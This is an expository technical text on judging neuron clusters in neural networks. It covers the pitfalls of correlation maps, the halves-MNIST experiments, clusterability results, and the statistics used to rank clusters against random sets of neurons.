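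Squaring the change in a neuron's activation removes its sign. For example, if a neuron subtracts one pixel from another, with weights 1 and −1, and the two pixels are independent and vary equally, replacing either pixel by its average produces the same mean squared change in activation. But the pixels' correlations with the activation are about 0.71 and −0.71, so a correlation map distinguishes the pixel that raises the activation from the one that lowers it.

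In Watanabe and colleagues' study of 20 by 20 pixel diagrams, one group of pixels at the centre of the image helped the network recognise a cross, a ribbon and a face. The cross and the ribbon have an X there, while the face is blank. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show whether the network relies on ink being present or absent.

*Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018) applies the same measure to single neurons and collects the results in a matrix V, with one row per neuron. It then approximates V as the product of two smaller matrices, T and U. Each row of U is a typical pattern of inputs and outputs, and each row of T lists how much of each pattern a neuron has. A neuron can therefore belong to several groups, which Ward's method doesn't allow. But the factorisation requires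 nonnegative numbers, so it can't use signed correlations, and the researcher has to choose the number of patterns beforehand.

Watanabe later ran this factorisation on the same digit and price networks as the correlation method, keeping the best of 10,000 attempts for each. The correlation maps showed more detail about the inputs and outputs, but this was judged by eye.

One advantage of the older measure is that it changes the input. In the community study, a network for the same three vegetables had one community that used last month's prices and another that also used older prices, especially those from one and two years before. Replacing the older prices changed the second community's activations, so the network was using them. This makes it more plausible that the seasonal correlation maps reflect the inputs the neurons depend on, although it doesn't confirm the map of any particular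 cluster.

### When pixels correlate with each other

A correlation map combines two things: which pixels a neuron reads, and how those pixels vary with the rest of the image. For a neuron that simply adds up weighted inputs, this has an exact form. The list of covariances between the pixels and the neuron is

cov(x, y) = Σₓw,

where w is the list of weights and Σₓ is the matrix of covariances between pixels. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use this relation to separate inputs that carry a signal from inputs that a model needs only for cancelling noise. If the pixels are independent and vary equally, the map is proportional to the weights. Otherwise each pixel's value in the map also includes contributions from the pixels it correlates with.

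Suppose a neuron reads only one pixel in a row, and the correlation between two pixels k apart is 0.9ᵏ. The neuron's correlation is then 1 with the pixel it reads, 0.9 with the pixels next to it, and 0.81 with the pixels after those. A map of these correlations shows a broad patch, even though the neuron reads only the pixel at its centre.

The same thing happens when the weights have no spatial pattern, for example when eight pixels correlate as before and the neuron's weights look like a series of coin tosses.

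| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Correlation with neuron | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.45 |

The map changes smoothly from positive on the left to negative on the right. The neuron weights every pixel equally strongly, and pixel 2 has a positive correlation despite its negative weight, so the map wrongly suggests that the neuron compares the two halves of the image. If the pixels were independent, every correlation would be 0.35 in size and have the same sign as the pixel's weight, so the map would look as irregular as the weights.

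Neighbouring pixels in real images are usually similar, and a pen stroke covers several of them. Almost any neuron's map will therefore have smooth light and dark areas, and averaging smooth maps gives another smooth map. A clear region in a map is therefore weak evidence of region selectivity on its own.

Watanabe and colleagues found a related problem in 2017. In one experiment, networks with higher modularity scores tended to make smaller errors on new data, with a correlation of −0.58. They then made some inputs increasingly dependent on others by mixing in shared inputs. The correlation persisted at moderate levels of dependence but weakened to −0.01 when shared inputs made up 80% of the mixture. They advise removing strongly dependent inputs before interpreting a network's structure. That may be possible in a table with a few redundant columns, but in an image it would mean removing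 most of the pixels.

When inputs are correlated with each other, a neuron's activity can also be uncorrelated with a pixel that the neuron uses. In an example that Gjølbye and colleagues use, the first input is a signal plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. A neuron with weights 1 and −1 subtracts the noise and recovers the signal exactly. The neuron needs the second input to do this, but its output has zero correlation with that input because the output contains no noise.

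A map can also be blank because a neuron responds to a combination of pixels. Suppose a neuron is active when exactly one of two independent pixels is on, and each pixel is on half the time. Knowing one pixel doesn't help predict the activation, so its correlation with each pixel is zero, even though the two pixels together determine it. Spearman correlation is also zero. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the same point about measures of importance that consider one feature at a time.

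### Checking a map against the network

Three other measurements depend more directly on what the neuron computes: its weights, its gradient and the effect of occlusion. The gradient measures how much the activation changes when a pixel changes slightly. Occlusion means replacing a pixel or a patch, for example with its average, and measuring how much the activation changes.

The table compares them with correlation in two cases. In the first, the neuron subtracts pixel 2 from pixel 1 to cancel shared noise, and the signal and the noise each have a variance of 1. In the second, the neuron reads only pixel 1, but the two pixels have a correlation of 0.9, and each has a variance of 1.

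| Measure | Cancelling noise: pixel 1 | Cancelling noise: pixel 2 | Reading one pixel: pixel 1 | Reading one pixel: pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Weight | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the correlation gives the wrong answer about which pixels the neuron uses. The weights are the easiest check for a neuron in the first layer, but neurons in later layers have no weights on pixels. If a cluster's map covers the left half of the image, its first-layer neurons should have most of their weight there. A border pixel that is always zero has no effect on training, so without a weight penalty it keeps its random starting weight. Multiplying each weight by how much its pixel varies helps correct for this.

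Correlation maps are useful even when the weights are known, because they show what in the data goes along with a neuron's result, while weights and gradients show how the neuron gets that result. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, show that the weights of a linear model depend largely on the noise it has to cancel. If the noise changes direction, the weights change too, even if the signal stays the same. In VGG16, a large image classifier, they found that directions learned from the data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than the neuron's weights did.

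Gradients work in any layer, but in a nonlinear network they differ from image to image, so one has to average them or look at many. *Feature salience* (2026) finds that the results of methods that assign importance to pixels, many of which are based on gradients, depend far more on low-level properties of the test images than on anything related to the model. It also criticises these methods for highlighting inputs that only cancel noise. This is a fault if one wants to know which pixels carry information about the label, but those inputs should be included if one wants to know which pixels affect a neuron.

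Occlusion is the most direct test of whether a cluster responds to a particular region. If a cluster responds to the left half of the image, replacing that half should change its activations a lot, and replacing the right half should change them little. Watanabe and colleagues occluded one pixel at a time before they used correlation maps. Occluding a single pixel may have too little effect if neighbouring pixels carry the same information, so larger patches are often more useful. But an image with one half averaged out is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may respond to it in unusual ways.

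### The missing statistical test

Watanabe did not test whether the clusters in the digit and price networks were more meaningful than other groups of neurons. In the 2018 paper, Watanabe acknowledges that there was no way to decide which clustering criterion best represents a network, or to compare methods quantitatively, because interpretability has no mathematical definition. The paper leaves a statistical evaluation to future work. The 2017 paper had already called for a hypothesis test or a statistical way of choosing between models.

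Comparing these clusters with random sets of neurons would not have been enough to show that the clusters respond to particular regions of the input. Ward's method groups neurons with similar feature vectors, which consist mostly of the maps. The maps in a cluster will therefore resemble one another more than those in a random set, even if no neuron in the network is selective for a region.

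## A test case with a known answer: two digits in one image

When each image shows a single digit, a cluster whose map covers the left side, like the one in Watanabe's network, may only be helping to separate digits that have ink there. Hod and colleagues avoid this ambiguity with halves-MNIST, a dataset in which each half of the image shows its own digit.

### Why two digits help

To make an image, Hod and colleagues pick two MNIST digits at random, squeeze each to half its width, and join them side by side. The label is the last digit of their sum. A 7 next to an 8 gets the label 5, because 7 + 8 = 15.

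A network can only get this right if it uses both digits. The natural approach is to recognise each digit separately and then combine the results, so we expect some neurons to respond to the left half and others to the right. Ordinary digit classification doesn't give us an expectation like this to check a clustering against.

Because the digits are independent, the pixels on one side carry almost no information about the pixels on the other. Across 10,000 images, the correlation between two unrelated pixels typically has a magnitude of about 0.01. Neighbouring pixels still correlate, so a neuron that reads one pixel on the left will have a broad patch in its map, but the patch stops at the middle of the image.

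One digit alone also hardly predicts the label, because each left digit appears with all ten labels about equally often. So a neuron can't correlate with the left half just because it helps to recognise a particular label.

For first-layer neurons we can be more precise. Since the halves are independent, the covariances Σₓw between the pixels and the neuron's pre-ReLU activation split into two separate parts:

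covariances with left pixels = Σ_L w_L, and covariances with right pixels = Σ_R w_R,

where w_L and w_R are the neuron's weights on each half and Σ_L and Σ_R are the covariances among the pixels within each half. The variance of the activation splits in the same way:

variance = w_L · Σ_L w_L + w_R · Σ_R w_R.

If the right half of the map is completely blank, Σ_R w_R is zero, and so is the right half's contribution to the variance. The neuron therefore ignores the right half on this data. A single blank pixel doesn't mean the neuron ignores that pixel, as we saw with the noise-cancelling neuron. The argument is exact for covariance and Pearson correlation, and should hold approximately for the Spearman correlations that Hod and colleagues use.

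### How a network can add two digits

Hod and colleagues also show that a small network can compute the label once the digits have been identified. Suppose each digit can take M values. The network has 2M inputs, one for each possible left digit and one for each possible right digit. Exactly one left input and one right input are 1. The hidden layer has M² neurons, one for every pair of digits. Each neuron receives the two inputs for its pair, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it is active only when both inputs are 1.

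For ordinary digits, M is 10 and there are 100 hidden neurons. If the image shows a 7 and an 8, the neuron for (7, 8) has an activation of 1. The other 99, including the 18 that share one digit with this pair, output 0. Each hidden neuron connects with a weight of 1 to the output for its pair's sum modulo 10, so the output for 5 gets a 1 and the others get 0. Ten pairs lead to each output.

The last hidden layer of the trained networks has more than 100 neurons, so it is large enough for this solution. But the construction starts from inputs that already identify the digits, so the earlier layers would have to identify them from the pixels. The construction also suggests that neurons that depend on only one half of the image should be more common in the early layers than in the last one, because a neuron that detects the pair (7, 8) depends on both halves.

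A network doesn't have to use separate neurons for the two halves of the image. Suppose the next layer uses a quantity L from the left half and a quantity R from the right. One neuron could compute L and another R, or one could compute L + R and the other L − R. The second pair carries the same information, since the next layer can add the two to get 2L and subtract them to get 2R. (With a ReLU in between, this takes a suitable bias or a few more neurons.) But both neurons in the second pair depend on both halves of the image. The known answer is therefore an expectation about how a sensible network would work, and it would be a real finding if each neuron depended on only one half.

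### What the maps looked like

Hod and colleagues trained fully connected networks on halves-MNIST and clustered the neurons in four ways, using either weights or activations and either the whole network or one layer at a time. They then used the test set to draw sign-aligned Spearman maps of the first-layer subclusters.

Almost all of the maps showed a response mainly to one half of the image, with all four clustering methods, including the two that don't use the activations. Under each map, Hod and colleagues show maps for four random sets of neurons, each the same size as the subcluster and from the same layer. These maps were less one-sided.

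Suppose every first-layer neuron follows just one half of the image, with equal numbers on each side. Three random neurons would all follow the same half about a quarter of the time, but 16 would do so only about once in 33,000 times. Most large random sets would therefore contain both kinds, and their maps would cover both halves even though every neuron is one-sided. Comparing the clusters with random sets therefore tests whether the clustering sorts neurons by side. Finding out how many neurons in the layer are one-sided would require maps of individual neurons.

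The maps are limited evidence because they cover only the first layer, where one-sided neurons are easiest to find and the question could have been settled directly from the weights. Hod and colleagues also judged the maps by eye. They call the clusters "significantly more coherent" than the random sets, but report no selectivity score or significance test for these maps. They present the experiment as an illustration of coherence, not as one of their main results.

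Each column contains a subcluster's map and the four random maps below it. Hod and colleagues scale the shading separately in each column, from 0 to 1, so a map can be compared with the random maps in its own column but not with maps in other columns. A column of weak correlations can look as striking as a column of strong ones, and the shade of grey that stands for zero correlation can differ between columns.

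A less obvious problem is that the activation-based clustering and the maps both use correlations between pixels and neurons. In these fully connected networks, the graph includes the pixels as nodes. The edge between a pixel and a neuron is their squared Spearman correlation, which is the square of that pixel's value in the neuron's map, except that the two are computed on different images. The algorithm is therefore likely to group neurons with similar maps. The weight-based clusterings don't use correlations, but they do group neurons that have large weights on the same pixels. Both effects make the clusters' advantage over random sets less surprising, though neither would produce one-sided maps if the neurons didn't tend to favour a side.

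### Putting a number on it

A simple left-right index would make the comparison numerical. The following is only an illustration, with invented values, and Hod and colleagues did not compute it. Take the average size of the correlations in each half of a map, ignoring their signs and leaving out pixels that never change. Then

index = (left − right) / (left + right).

The index is 1 if a map covers only the left half, −1 if it covers only the right, and 0 if both halves are equally strong. Its absolute value measures selectivity for either side.

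| Map | Left | Right | Index | Size of index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Random set 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Random set 2 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Random set 3 | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| Random set 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The cluster ranks first of five, which is weak evidence by itself because a fifth random set in its place would also rank first one time in five. The evidence would be much stronger if many clusters all ranked first.

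The index can depend on whether we compute it from the average map or from each neuron's own map. The next table shows examples with groups of two neurons and each half reduced to a single pixel.

| Group | First neuron (left, right) | Second neuron (left, right) | Average map | Index of average map | Average index of the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the left | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0 | 1 | 1 |
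| One follows each side | 0.6, 0 | 0, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 1 (ignoring signs) |
| Both follow both sides | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, −0.4 | 0.4, 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last group, neither neuron is one-sided, but the right half cancels out in the average. Sign alignment doesn't prevent this, because the two maps have a cosine of 0 and the procedure leaves them unchanged. If both halves contribute equally to each neuron, the two neurons' activations are uncorrelated, so an activation-based method would be unlikely to group them. A weight-based method ignores signs, so it might well group them. A convincing result would need a high index for both the average map and the individual neurons.

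The index also doesn't depend on how strong a map is. Correlations of 0.03 and 0.005 give the same 0.71 as correlations of 0.30 and 0.05, so one should report the strength as well. For first-layer neurons, a better version replaces the average correlations with the two parts of the variance given earlier. It measures how much each half contributes to the neuron's activation and doesn't need a map.

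### Same digit or different digits

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) had earlier used the same kind of images to test whether a task with separate parts makes the whole network easier to divide. They suspected that clusters form because different parts of a network compute different things independently, and they compared two datasets. In "halves-diff", the two digits are random and the label is their sum modulo 10, as in Hod and colleagues' experiment. In "halves-same", both digits are the same and the label is that digit. A network can solve halves-same using only one half of the image, so there is less need to divide the work.

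They built the same two datasets from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten numbered classes. For each condition, they trained five networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and measured them before and after pruning 90% of their weights.

Filan and colleagues cluster the weight graph into 12 groups and use the n-cut to measure absolute clusterability, with a lower n-cut meaning a more clusterable network. They omit the factor of ½, so their values are twice those from the formula given earlier. To measure relative clusterability, they compare the network's n-cut with those of 50 copies with the weights shuffled within each layer. Filan's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), includes this study and gives the averages.

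| Dataset | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same | No | 10.04 | 10.10 | 2 of 5 |
| MNIST, diff | No | 9.87 | 10.31 | 5 of 5 |
| MNIST, same | Yes | 8.92 | 9.04 | 3 of 5 |
| MNIST, diff | Yes | 8.46 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion, same | No | 9.78 | 9.92 | 4 of 5 |
| Fashion, diff | No | 9.88 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
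| Fashion, same | Yes | 8.45 | 8.80 | 4 of 5 |
| Fashion, diff | Yes | 8.64 | 9.05 | 5 of 5 |

All 20 halves-diff networks had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles, compared with 13 of the 20 halves-same networks. Relative clusterability therefore rose, as predicted, but absolute clusterability did not rise consistently. The halves-diff networks had lower n-cuts than the halves-same networks with MNIST but higher n-cuts with Fashion-MNIST.

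The two measures disagree on Fashion-MNIST because the shuffled networks also differ. Before pruning, the shuffled halves-diff networks have an average n-cut of 10.25, compared with 9.92 for the shuffled halves-same networks. Training on halves-diff produced weights that cluster less well when randomly arranged, and their better arrangement in the trained networks did not quite offset this.

Halves-diff is also harder than halves-same. With MNIST, the networks reached about 99% accuracy on halves-same and 92% on halves-diff. With Fashion-MNIST, they reached 93–94% and 71–72%. The extra structure in the halves-diff networks could therefore come partly from the task's difficulty rather than from its having two parts. Filan calls the overall results on which datasets lead to clusterable networks ambiguous and says that no simple theory predicts them.

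Relative clusterability alone is poor evidence that a network has divided a task into parts, as other experiments in the thesis show. One trained networks on 3,000 images of noise with random labels, a task with no parts to separate. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clusterable than their shuffles. After pruning, their average n-cut was 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffles. That gap is about as large as the one for pruned networks on Fashion halves-diff.

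Another experiment mixed MNIST with LINES, a dataset of images of vertical lines labeled by the number of lines. If separate groups of neurons handled the two kinds of image, one might expect a lower n-cut for the mixture than for either dataset alone. The average n-cut of pruned networks was 7.36 for LINES and 8.88 for MNIST, and the mixture fell in between at 7.96. Giving digits and lines separate labels raised it to 8.26.

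The results of a regression task fitted the theory better. The networks received two numbers, x and y, and had to compute 512 polynomials, such as x + x²y. Only eight terms containing x or y appear in these polynomials, and each appears in half of them, so it would make sense for a network to compute each term once and reuse it. In five of the six training conditions, all five networks were more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves.

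Convolutional networks tend to discard position, so for them Filan and colleagues put the two pictures in separate input channels, like the colours of a photograph, instead of side by side. In all four comparisons, the networks trained on different digits or clothes had lower n-cuts than those trained on matching ones. But only 4 of the 20 networks trained on different pictures had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles, compared with none of the 20 trained on matching pictures.

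These experiments measure how easily a network's weights divide into groups. They don't test which half of the image each group responds to, so they can neither confirm nor contradict Hod and colleagues' maps.

### Networks with modules built in

Another approach is to build the groups into the network and test whether each takes on its own part of the task. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, gave a network two modules of 25 neurons each. In the main experiment, each module received an image of one digit. The modules were recurrent, so their neurons fed back into one another over several time steps. Every neuron connected to all the others in its own module, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules existed.

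If the two digits were both odd or both even, the correct answer was one of them; otherwise, it was the other. To balance the task, the network also had to report the remaining digit. Each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module only one bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even. If separate modules were enough to produce separate functions, the modules should have developed them on this task.

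Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- Probing trains a second network to read each digit from one module's activity.
- Ablation trains a second network to read the digits from both modules, then removes one module and measures the loss of accuracy.
- The correlation measure keeps one digit fixed, varies the other, and checks how similar the module's activity remains.

They compared these scores with the modularity of the connections, which for this design is

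Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Q is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches 0.5 as the connections between the modules disappear. Even when Q was above 0.4, which researchers would usually consider very modular, the modules were only weakly specialised. All three measures rose sharply only near the maximum Q. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to p ≈ 0.11, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. With a single connection each way, Q is about 0.498. A module can apparently pass on far more than one bit through 69 connections, and training doesn't prevent this.

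The modules specialised less when the two digits were more likely to be the same. This fits the idea behind halves-same, since a module with information about one digit then also has some information about the other. The modules specialised more when their inputs came from separate sets of letters, and when a bottleneck of five neurons limited what reached the output.

In another version, both modules received both digits. This is closer to halves-MNIST, where every first-layer neuron has access to the whole image. Specialisation was much lower and depended mainly on module size. The modules specialised when one module was too small to recognise both digits by itself.

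The two studies examine specialisation differently, so Hod and colleagues could still find it in their networks, even though those had far more neurons and might be expected to show little. Béna and Goodman fix the modules before training and test what information each one holds. A module with some neurons for the left digit and some for the right would count as unspecialised, but a clustering algorithm applied after training could still separate the two kinds.

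Timing may also explain part of the difference. When the modules had many connections between them, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. If the digits were noisy and changed at every step, it kept falling over time. When only one digit was visible, the other module began to specialise in that digit as well. The layers of an ordinary network are loosely similar to time steps, because each layer can further mix information from the two halves. The first layer might then be the most one-sided, and the halves-MNIST maps would be weak evidence about later layers.

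*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) also reports that a task with separate parts doesn't guarantee separate groups of neurons. In recurrent networks trained on a memory task with two independent channels, neurons developed mixed selectivity unless training also reduced the information shared between two predefined groups of neurons.

Forcing the weights into clusters may not help either. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that this lowers accuracy without giving the groups meaningful roles, although Filan and colleagues had found little loss of accuracy in small fully connected networks. The 2026 method instead makes groups of neurons compete for inputs during training, and the resulting groups' activity correlates with particular classes.

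## Comparing a cluster with random sets of neurons

In their main test, Hod and colleagues rank every subcluster against random sets of neurons and combine the ranks over the whole network. They combine the ranks because a network can contain dozens of subclusters, and it is unlikely that many of them would rank ahead of all their random sets by chance.

### The procedure

The test needs one number per subcluster, with higher numbers meaning more of the property in question. It could be the subcluster's importance (how much the network's accuracy falls when a researcher removes those neurons) or the left-right index from the halves-MNIST example. For each subcluster, the researcher then follows four steps:

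1. Measure the subcluster.
2. Draw 19 random sets of neurons from the same layer, each as large as the subcluster.
3. Measure every random set in the same way.
4. Count the random sets that score higher than the subcluster. If there are b of them, the percentile rank is (b + 0.5) / 20.

Lower ranks are better: a subcluster that beats all 19 random sets gets a rank of 0.025, the next position gets 0.075, and a subcluster that loses to all of them gets 0.975. Accuracy on 10,000 test images changes in steps of 0.01 percentage points, so ties are possible, and it makes sense to count a tied set as half. Hod and colleagues leave out subclusters that consist of a single neuron or a whole layer. For a whole layer, every random set would be identical to the subcluster.

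The null hypothesis is that the subcluster is another random set. If so, the 20 sets are interchangeable, and the subcluster is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, whatever the distribution of the measure. The p value is the probability of doing at least this well under the null hypothesis, which is (b + 1) / 20 here. The added 1 counts the subcluster itself. Without it, a subcluster that ranked first would have a p value of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that if the 1 is left out, a test of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws for each would give about 30 genes a p value of zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them.

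### Matching the random sets

The random sets need to be the same size as the subcluster because size affects almost any measure. Removing 40 neurons usually does more damage than removing 4, so a large subcluster would look important next to small random sets, whichever neurons it contained. Small sets tend to score higher on one-sidedness because their neurons are more likely to follow the same half of the image by chance.

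The layer matters for similar reasons. Sixteen neurons are a quarter of a 64-neuron layer but 3% of a 512-neuron layer, and first-layer neurons depend on the pixels more directly than later ones. If the random sets came from anywhere in the network, a subcluster might do better than them only because of its layer.

*PhysSAE* (2026) intervenes on each feature of a sparse autoencoder and compares it with the ten other features closest to it in average activation and in decoder norm, the size of what a feature adds to the reconstructed activations. Similar matching for clusters would prevent a subcluster from outscoring its comparison sets merely because it contains the most active neurons. However, the ten closest matches aren't a random draw, so a rank among them doesn't translate directly into a p value. And if neurons are important because they are very active, matching on activity would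 hide a real difference.

The random sets also have to go through every later step, including sign alignment. Suppose all the neurons in a layer have the same map, except that the signs are random. Without alignment, the average of three such maps has full strength a quarter of the time and a third of full strength otherwise, so its mean strength is half. With alignment, it always has full strength. If a researcher aligned only the subcluster, it would look twice as strong as the random sets on average, even though the maps differ only in sign.

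The subcluster's map and the random maps also need a common scale, so that weak correlations don't look as vivid as strong ones.

### The Fisher statistic

To combine the ranks p₁, …, pₙ of a network's n subclusters, Hod and colleagues compute

Fisher statistic = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ).

| Position among the 20 sets | Percentile rank p | Contribution, −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 3.69 |
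| 2nd | 0.075 | 2.59 |
| 6th | 0.275 | 1.29 |
| 8th | 0.375 | 0.98 |
| 10th | 0.475 | 0.74 |
| 20th | 0.975 | 0.025 |

The 20 possible contributions add up to 19.66, so they average 0.98, which is the expected value if the subclusters are no better than random sets. If p could take any value between 0 and 1, the average would be exactly 1. Most of the difference comes from first place, where the rank 0.025 stands for all the values from 0 to 0.05. The average of −ln p over that range is 4.00, while −ln 0.025 is 3.69.

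Good ranks count for much more than bad ones. A first place is 2.71 above the baseline and a last place is 0.96 below it, so one first place nearly offsets three last places.

The chi-squared distribution can be used to calculate how often chance would produce a Fisher statistic this high. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. The sum of −2 ln p over n independent ranks, which is 2n times the Fisher statistic, then follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom.

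Suppose five of ten subclusters rank first against their random sets and five rank last. The Fisher statistic is (5 × 3.69 + 5 × 0.025) / 10, or about 1.86. Multiplying by 20 gives 37.1, and a chi-squared variable with 20 degrees of freedom is at least that large with probability 0.011. The result is significant at the usual 0.05 level, although the typical subcluster is no better than chance and half of them rank below every random set.

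Hod and colleagues consider such a result positive because the clustering has found some subclusters that stand out. That is reasonable if the aim is to find groups that deserve a closer look, but the result would not support a claim that the clusters are important in general.

The result also depends on centring the ranks. With ordinary p values, which run from 0.05 for first place to 1 for last, the same ten subclusters would give a statistic of 1.50 and a combined p value of 0.07. Ordinary p values are too conservative here because they can take only 20 values. *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values* (2025) describes this as a general problem with discrete tests.

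The centred ranks are known as mid-p-values. Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, prove that −ln p has a mean and variance below 1 for any such discrete p. For the 20 ranks here, they are 0.98 and 0.85. Fisher's method is therefore conservative if the number of ranks is large enough and the ranks are independent and identically distributed. For a small number of ranks, they give an upper bound on the p value, which is 0.09 in the example. That bound covers every kind of discrete p value, so it is probably much too high for 20 evenly spaced ranks.

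### Several networks and many tests

For the smaller architectures, Hod and colleagues train five networks in each condition and get a p value from each. They average the five values and look up the average in the Bates distribution, which describes the mean of n independent numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that this mean is at most x is

(1/n!) × Σ (−1)ᵏ × C(n, k) × (nx − k)ⁿ,

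where k runs from 0 to the largest whole number not above nx, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. (Hod and colleagues print the last exponent as n − 1, but it should be n.) With five networks, an average p value of 0.3 becomes 0.06, and an average of 0.1 becomes 0.0003.

They could have used Fisher's method again, but it would have given a single unusual network too much influence. If one network has a p value of 0.0001 and the other four have 0.5, Fisher's method gives 0.008, while the Bates method gives 0.23. The Bates result seems more sensible when all five networks come from the same training setup.

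Each combination of architecture, clustering method and measure now has one p value. With dozens of tests, some p values will fall below 0.05 by chance. Hod and colleagues correct for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results at or below a chosen level, here 5%. The procedure sorts the m p values and finds the largest j for which the jth smallest is at or below j × 0.05 / m. It then counts the j smallest p values as significant.

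| j | p value | Limit, j × 0.05 / 5 | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.05 | No |

The second result exceeds its own limit but still counts, because the third one passes. In Hod and colleagues' experiments, the cut-off was 0.025, so half the tests passed. They note that the procedure relies on independent experiments. Theirs weren't fully independent, because they analysed the same networks with four clustering methods and several measures. This may not matter much, since the procedure also works under some forms of positive dependence.

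### The effect measure

Ranks ignore how much better a subcluster is. Hod and colleagues therefore also report an effect measure, the average over subclusters of

2x / (x + μ),

where x is the subcluster's measurement and μ is the mean of its random sets. It runs from 0 to 2, and a subcluster that equals the average random set scores 1. A score of 1.05 means that the subcluster is about 10% higher. They avoid the simpler ratio x/μ because μ can be zero. If removing a subcluster improves accuracy, x is negative, and they replace it with 0. An effect measure counts as notable if it is more than two standard errors from 1 in the expected direction. Filan explains that the standard errors treat the networks as a sample of all those that training might have produced.

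The next table shows how the two scores can disagree. The measurements are invented.

| Ten subclusters | Measurements relative to μ | Fisher statistic | p value | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five come first, five come last | Five at 1.5, five at 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.011 | 0.93 |
| All come sixth of 20 | All at 1.1 | 1.29 | 0.17 | 1.05 |

In the second row, every subcluster is slightly better than average, and the effect measure detects this. The Fisher test is not significant, even though ten independent subclusters would all rank sixth or better by chance only about six times in a million. Fisher's method is much more sensitive to a few excellent ranks than to many slightly good ones.

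The first row also shows a weakness of the effect measure. The ten measurements average exactly μ, but the score is 0.93, because a measurement below μ lowers the score more than one equally far above μ raises it. Even random sets therefore tend to score below 1. Suppose that removing a random set usually lowers accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, but one set in ten lowers it by 5.5. The mean drop is 1 point, so a typical set scores 0.67 and the rare one scores 1.69, for an average of 0.77. An effect measure below 1 therefore doesn't show that clusters are worse than random sets, while a value above 1 is stronger evidence than it seems. This may be why one of Hod and colleagues' conditions has an effect measure of only 0.65 even though its Fisher statistic is 1.00, close to chance.

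### Ranks that depend on one another

The chi-squared test assumes that the ranks are independent. But subclusters in the same layer are drawn from the same fixed set of neurons, without overlap, so their ranks would be related even if the neurons were assigned at random.

For importance, the ranks of subclusters in the same layer are usually negatively related. Suppose a layer has two subclusters of equal size and each neuron adds a fixed amount to the network's accuracy. Any important neuron in one subcluster is missing from the other, so when one ranks high, the other ranks low. If the ranks were exactly opposite in five such layers, chance would produce five first and five last places only once in 100,000 times, and the chi-squared p value of 0.011 would be far too high.

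One-sidedness can have the opposite effect. Suppose half the neurons in a layer respond to the left side of the image and half to the right, again with two subclusters of equal size. If one subcluster has extra left-side neurons, the other has equally many extra right-side neurons. Both are then equally one-sided and should have about the same rank, so ten subclusters provide only about five independent ranks. A Fisher statistic of 1.86 would then have a p value of 0.046 instead of 0.011. The dependence should be weaker in layers with many subclusters. If the importances of 16 equal subclusters add up to a fixed total, the correlation between any two is only −1/15.

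Brown's method adjusts Fisher's test for known correlations. In a simulation of two tests on medical data, *Zero and Tail Treatment Effect Heterogeneity Test for Semicontinuous Biomarkers* (2025) finds that positive correlation makes Fisher's test produce too many false positives and that Brown's method fixes this. But *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence* (2020) shows that Brown's p values are still too small when the significance level is very strict. Hod and colleagues' smallest p value, 8 × 10⁻¹²¹, shouldn't be taken literally because it comes from an uncorrected chi-squared test.

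### More draws and shuffled labels

Nineteen random sets are enough for a valid test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that the number of draws affects only the test's power and the smallest p value it can give. But ranks based on 19 draws are noisy. A subcluster that is better than 95% of all possible random sets will beat all 19 only 38% of the time.

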